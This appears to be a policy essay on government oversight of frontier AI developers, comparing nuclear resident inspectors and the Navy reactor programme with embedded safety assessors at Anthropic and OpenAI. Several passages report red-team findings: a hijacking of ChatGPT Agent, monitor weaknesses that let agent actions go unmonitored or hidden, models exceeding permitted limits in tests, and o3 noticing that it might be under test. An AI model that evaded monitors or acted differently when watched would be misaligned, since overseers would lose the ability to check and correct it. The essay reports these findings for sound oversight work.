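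The American team had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The team found two security flaws but at first believed that OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. After further analysis, it combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and this attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. A team without experts in both conventional security and AI agents might have stopped at its first conclusion, as might a competent team whose access had run out by then.

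UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave the institute internal policy documents and versions of its models with some protections removed, and the two teams met weekly. TMCnet reports that the institute filed more than a dozen vulnerability reports, and that OpenAI's fixes included retraining a model.

These accounts come from OpenAI, which benefits from a reputation for cooperating, and the number of flaws found is a poor measure of how many remain. But public employees found flaws that the company thought serious enough to fix, which is good evidence that a government can build the expertise.

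Access is the weaker point because the agreements are voluntary. In September, Anthropic withheld a model from a British institute, and a bigger budget would not have changed that. A public laboratory can always test a model as an ordinary customer after its release, but by then other customers already have it, and the laboratory sees only the model's replies.

A public body that runs dangerous tests itself also takes on their hazards, as UK AISI found when models went beyond their permitted limits during its July test. It needs containment at least as good as it would require of a company.

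### Borrowing a federal research centre

A government that cannot hire enough specialists could use specialists it already funds. The US government sponsors federally funded research and development centres, which universities and nonprofits run under long-term agreements. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal for the classified cyber tests would have the Defense Department designate which centres act as assessors. The candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a MITRE centre for national security engineering, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

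These centres have worked on AI and cybersecurity before, and they know the agencies that run the tests. The proposal would add a step between the developer and the deciding agency, which would take time and money. The Federation considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

It compares the arrangement to FedRAMP, the programme through which the government approves cloud services after an outside assessor has checked them. The procedures are similar, but the payment differs because cloud companies generally hire their own FedRAMP assessors.

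The centres are contractors too, so the government would still rely on outside expertise. Getting it from people who do not sell frontier models would be a real improvement. But a centre that gets much of its income from the Defense Department may hesitate to contradict it, and in 2026 the department was fighting a court case against Anthropic, whose models the centre might assess.

### Inspectors who work at the plant

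Public laboratories can test how a product behaves, but an overseer needs someone on site to learn how a company runs it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. Federal rules require the plant's owner to give them office space and, once they have met the plant's security and radiation rules, the same immediate access as regular employees. Employees may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

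A resident inspector walks through the plant, watches maintenance and safety tests, attends meetings and reads the company's records of its own problems. The inspector can check reports against the equipment, for example by looking at a pump that was recorded as repaired. Resident inspectors mainly reduce the agency's informational dependence, though they also give it a steady supply of people who know how a reactor works in practice.

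An invented example shows why permanent presence matters. Suppose a plant switches off an alarm for two weeks at some point in the year. If an inspector makes one three-week visit, the chance that any of it overlaps with the outage is about

(3 + 2) / 52 ≈ 0.10

or 10 percent. Four evenly spaced visits of one week raise the chance to

4 × (1 + 2) / 52 ≈ 0.23

A resident inspector is there for the whole outage, though somebody still has to notice that the alarm is silent.

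Other regulators use the same method with different powers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, gives examples including American banks with assets over $500 billion, where the national bank regulator keeps examiners on site continuously. American slaughterhouses may not process animals for human food unless a federal inspector is continuously present, so production stops if the inspector is absent, whereas a reactor can keep running without inspectors on site.

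People who share a building for years may start to trust each other too much. Nuclear inspectors therefore rotate between sites, and some senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. The drawback of rotation is that each new inspector has to learn the plant.

Resident inspectors can also miss serious damage. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold the pressure. The commission's resident inspectors had not found the damage. Even when an inspector gives a clear warning, someone at headquarters has to be willing to stop the plant. In 2001, the commission's headquarters had prepared an order that would have shut Davis-Besse for an inspection by 31 December, but it accepted the company's offer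 to shut down in mid-February instead.

That willingness depends partly on politics. In Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, Trump told the commission to rewrite its regulations and to revise its reactor oversight process to reduce "unnecessary burdens". The commission could do this without weakening oversight if it cuts paperwork and keeps the time inspectors spend in the plant. But if it cuts the specialists who support its inspectors, the inspectors may find just as many faults and have nobody to tell them which ones matter.

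### Why the Navy's reactor programme can rely on contractors

The US Navy's reactor programme relies heavily on private companies and has kept strong control over them. Contractors run its two main laboratories, Bettis and Knolls, and private firms make the reactors and build the ships. The programme reports that it has never had a reactor accident. Two American nuclear submarines sank in the 1960s, but the Navy does not attribute either loss to a reactor accident.

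One reason is that the programme gave the work to contractors but kept the technical decisions. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led it for more than three decades, filled its headquarters with engineers who questioned the contractors' designs in detail and whose approval was required. He held that officials who delegate a task remain fully responsible for it. At Y-12, by contrast, federal officials thought a policy of delegation forbade them to insist on a repair.

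The headquarters also has representatives at the laboratories and shipyards who report directly to it. They resemble resident inspectors, except that they represent the customer and owner as well as the regulator. The director serves for eight years, long enough to see whether an early decision was a mistake. The engineers stay in practice because they work on one reactor design after another and follow each reactor through to disposal.

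Another advantage is that the government owns the laboratories. Companies including Westinghouse, General Electric, Bechtel and Fluor have run them at different times, but the buildings and much of the expertise stayed in place when contractors changed. This continuity reduces operational dependence in a way that no inspector can.

The programme also seems to encourage people to report bad news. It was among the agencies that recorded far more problems than the Energy Department's contractors did, and the board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia noted that the programme's managers look for dissenting opinions when nobody offers one.

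The US naval reactor programme shows close technical oversight in a favourable light, but it would be difficult to copy. It has one customer, a narrow family of technologies and secure funding, and any of these might explain its record as well as its style of oversight does. It also largely regulates itself and works in secret, so outsiders have limited means of checking that record. Its technical rigour did not prevent every conflict of interest. In 1985 the Navy Secretary censured Hyman Rickover, who had led the programme, for accepting gifts worth more than $67,000 from General Dynamics, which built submarines for the Navy.

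CAISSI could hire demanding engineers and give its director a long term, but it could not be an owner like the Navy, because the developers own their models.

### The case for embedded assessors

Embedded assessors are a private version of resident inspectors. They work inside an AI developer with access to its systems, staff and documents, but they come from an outside research group or company, and a contract sets out what they may do. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting such a team with "ongoing access". The team would have desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access".

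METR had already tried the idea at Anthropic in March. Charnock and colleagues describe how one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In one case, changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify an agent's activity, making that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure. Another bug had left some agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours.

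A second trial took place at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, alongside the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to examine how the company monitored its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report and said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards. The evaluators had not verified the patches. They had agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

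In both trials, short visits by one or two people uncovered faults that the developers' staff had missed. An outsider with access only to a finished model could hardly have found these faults, because they were in the developers' monitoring, not the model.

Access during training may be just as useful. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 model. At the start of one phase of training, the model mentioned 2 percent of the time that it might be in a test, and this later rose to more than 20 percent. A model can also learn to stop writing such thoughts down. An assessor who can examine versions saved during training can see the behaviour rise and disappear, even if the released version shows no sign of it.

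Developers have some reason to be nervous about hosting assessors. Assessors overhear conversations and see secrets they were not looking for, and a court can order a company to hand over what they wrote. A court made Capital One, an American bank, hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Hosting assessors also takes up engineers' and lawyers' time. But secrets may be safer with assessors who use the company's computers in its offices than with evaluators who connect from outside. During the summer trial, the equipment OpenAI issued never left the premises.

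Some staff may also censor themselves when assessors are in the building, or move awkward discussions to channels the assessors cannot see. Charnock and colleagues therefore want assessors to compare interviews with documents and direct tests of the systems.

### What Anthropic has given METR

The talks over terms were difficult. Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA. Anthropic later became more open in the negotiations.

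Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

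Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, though it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. METR takes donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, but developers give it free access to their models.

Anthropic offers evaluators three tiers of terms, and only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval but see less than METR does.

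Two METR reports from November show what wide access can achieve and how redactions can limit its value to outsiders. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said this work began before the embedded programme and is separate from it. Still, the access was similar. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked with Anthropic for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews.

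METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Given the wide range of plausible figures, readers would want to know which evidence pointed to the high end.

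For the other report, METR checked Anthropic's August risk report against a private version and internal data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that it was plausible the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, and nobody could have reached that conclusion from the public report alone.

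In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the evidence from the public, since faster rivals would add to the risk METR was assessing, but a much weaker one for keeping it from a government overseer that has secure computers and sells no models. An official with a right to read the unredacted report could check METR's reasoning without making the sensitive details public.

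### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced AI safety agreements with four organisations on 16 November. California had just sued the company, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI linked the agreements to its promises under the White House accord.

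Each organisation has its own subject. Apollo Research will assign six people for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers. They will examine four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not provoke such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model did plan it, its reasoning would be detectable.

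METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. METR can choose its own priorities within agreed limits. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners and credits OpenAI for acting voluntarily. But he argues that the terms do not meet Altman's promise of employee-like access. He also finds it telling that OpenAI's announcement cited the accord but not the stronger promise of 12 September. He thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work for OpenAI. He cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it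 down.

The details support much of his criticism. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read Slack, the messaging system OpenAI's employees use. OpenAI can also limit what Apollo sees for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons.

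Another rule limits what Apollo may publish. For example, Apollo can report an engineer's remark that a monitoring system was off for a week only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but combined with the approved list, it makes the assessors a poor channel for an employee who is worried about what a manager might do.

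OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. OpenAI also has a reasonable argument for limiting access to Slack, because internal messages mix safety matters with personal information and unrelated business. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty but still recommend access to internal messages. A developer could let assessors search the channels its safety teams use without giving them access to every conversation in the company.

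The fairest comparison for judging Altman's promise is with an employee who assesses the same risks, who would presumably use Slack and talk to colleagues without needing permission. By that standard, OpenAI's arrangement falls short of the promise, and Anthropic's comes much closer. The promise can also be read more narrowly, since no employee sees everything.

### The terms compared

Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a developer and its assessors should settle before they start. The table compares their recommendations with what the two companies have arranged.

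| Question | GovAI paper's recommendation | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can assessors examine? | At least agent monitoring, agents' permissions and model alignment | Risks, incidents and company practices | A separate subject for each, mostly alignment and monitoring |
| How do they gather information? | The same access as staff who do similar work, including interviews and internal messages | Roughly the same as internal risk teams, without customer data, privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, code, data and records; no Slack; pre-approved staff for Apollo |
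| How long do they stay? | Continuously | Amodei promised ongoing access | Four months for Apollo; unclear for the others |
| When do they assess? | All the time, with extra inquiries after serious incidents | Ongoing; triggers for extra inquiries unclear | In a first phase, with later work planned |
| What terms protect them? | Access rights, independence and legal protection, agreed beforehand | METR takes no payment; legal protection unclear | OpenAI can limit Apollo's access on stated grounds; legal protection unclear |
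| What can they publish? | Detailed reports at least quarterly, with narrow redactions | No company veto; METR can criticise redactions | Two reports from Apollo, which can explain the effect of redactions; staff statements need confirmation |
| Whom can they alert? | A senior safety executive, then the board | Unclear | Unclear |

The last row may matter most. If an assessor discovers that agents can escape and the responsible manager disagrees, a report three months later will not help much. Charnock and colleagues recommend naming a senior employee who has to answer for the company's response, with the board as the next step. They also want the worst unresolved cases to reach a government body eventually, but accept that developers may refuse this while the arrangement is voluntary.

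A longer stay also lets evaluators check repairs. In the summer trial, the evaluators left before they could check OpenAI's. A permanent team could have tried the same attack again the following week, but permanent teams need more people, and few groups have enough. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which creates the same risk of a shared blind spot as SecureBio's work for two governments.

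### From invited guests to inspectors

An embedded assessor can see as much as a resident inspector and still have a weaker position. Federal rules give the nuclear inspector access, and the plant's owner cannot choose someone else. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their assessors and don't have to renew the arrangement. Developers that never invite an assessor also avoid any embarrassment an assessment might cause.

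A law could change this without requiring the government to do all the work itself. It could require every large developer to host a team of assessors, and have a public body choose the team and receive its full report. The government would then have the evidence while still relying on the assessors' expertise. Officials could join the teams for a year at a time, which would also teach them how developers work.

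The cost need not be large. A team of six at each of the five developers with American testing agreements would need

5 × 6 = 30 people

Employing 30 people would cost $9 million a year, assuming $300,000 each including overheads. That is almost all of CAISSI's present budget, but only about a fifth of what the Energy Department's inspector general requested to audit contractors' costs. Recruiting enough people with the right skills would probably be harder than getting the money.

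Neither inspectors nor assessors could run a developer's systems if the company failed or withdrew. Of the arrangements described here, only the Navy's addresses this problem, through ownership. The table shows which kind of dependence each remedy reduces.

| Remedy | Operational dependence | Expert dependence | Informational dependence | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public testing laboratory | Reduced for testing, but not for running the product | Greatly reduced | Reduced only as far as the company supplies models and records | Specialist staff and secure facilities | The company withholds a model, or the staff leave |
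| Federally funded research centre | Reduced for testing | Reduced, though the expertise stays outside the agency | Little change without a right of access | An extra step before each decision | The centre defers to the department that funds it |
| Resident inspectors | No change | Reduced gradually, as inspectors learn the site | Greatly reduced | Permanent staff at every site | Inspectors grow too trusting, miss a fault or get no support from headquarters |
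| Strong technical headquarters with government-owned sites, as in the Navy's programme | Reduced, because another contractor can take over | Greatly reduced | Greatly reduced | Decades of investment and public ownership | Secrecy hides the overseer's own mistakes |
| Embedded assessors | No change | Reduced if officials can use the assessors' expertise | Greatly reduced for the assessors; for the government and the public, it depends on what they may disclose | Scarce assessors and the developer's staff time | The developer narrows the access, redacts the evidence or ends the arrangement |
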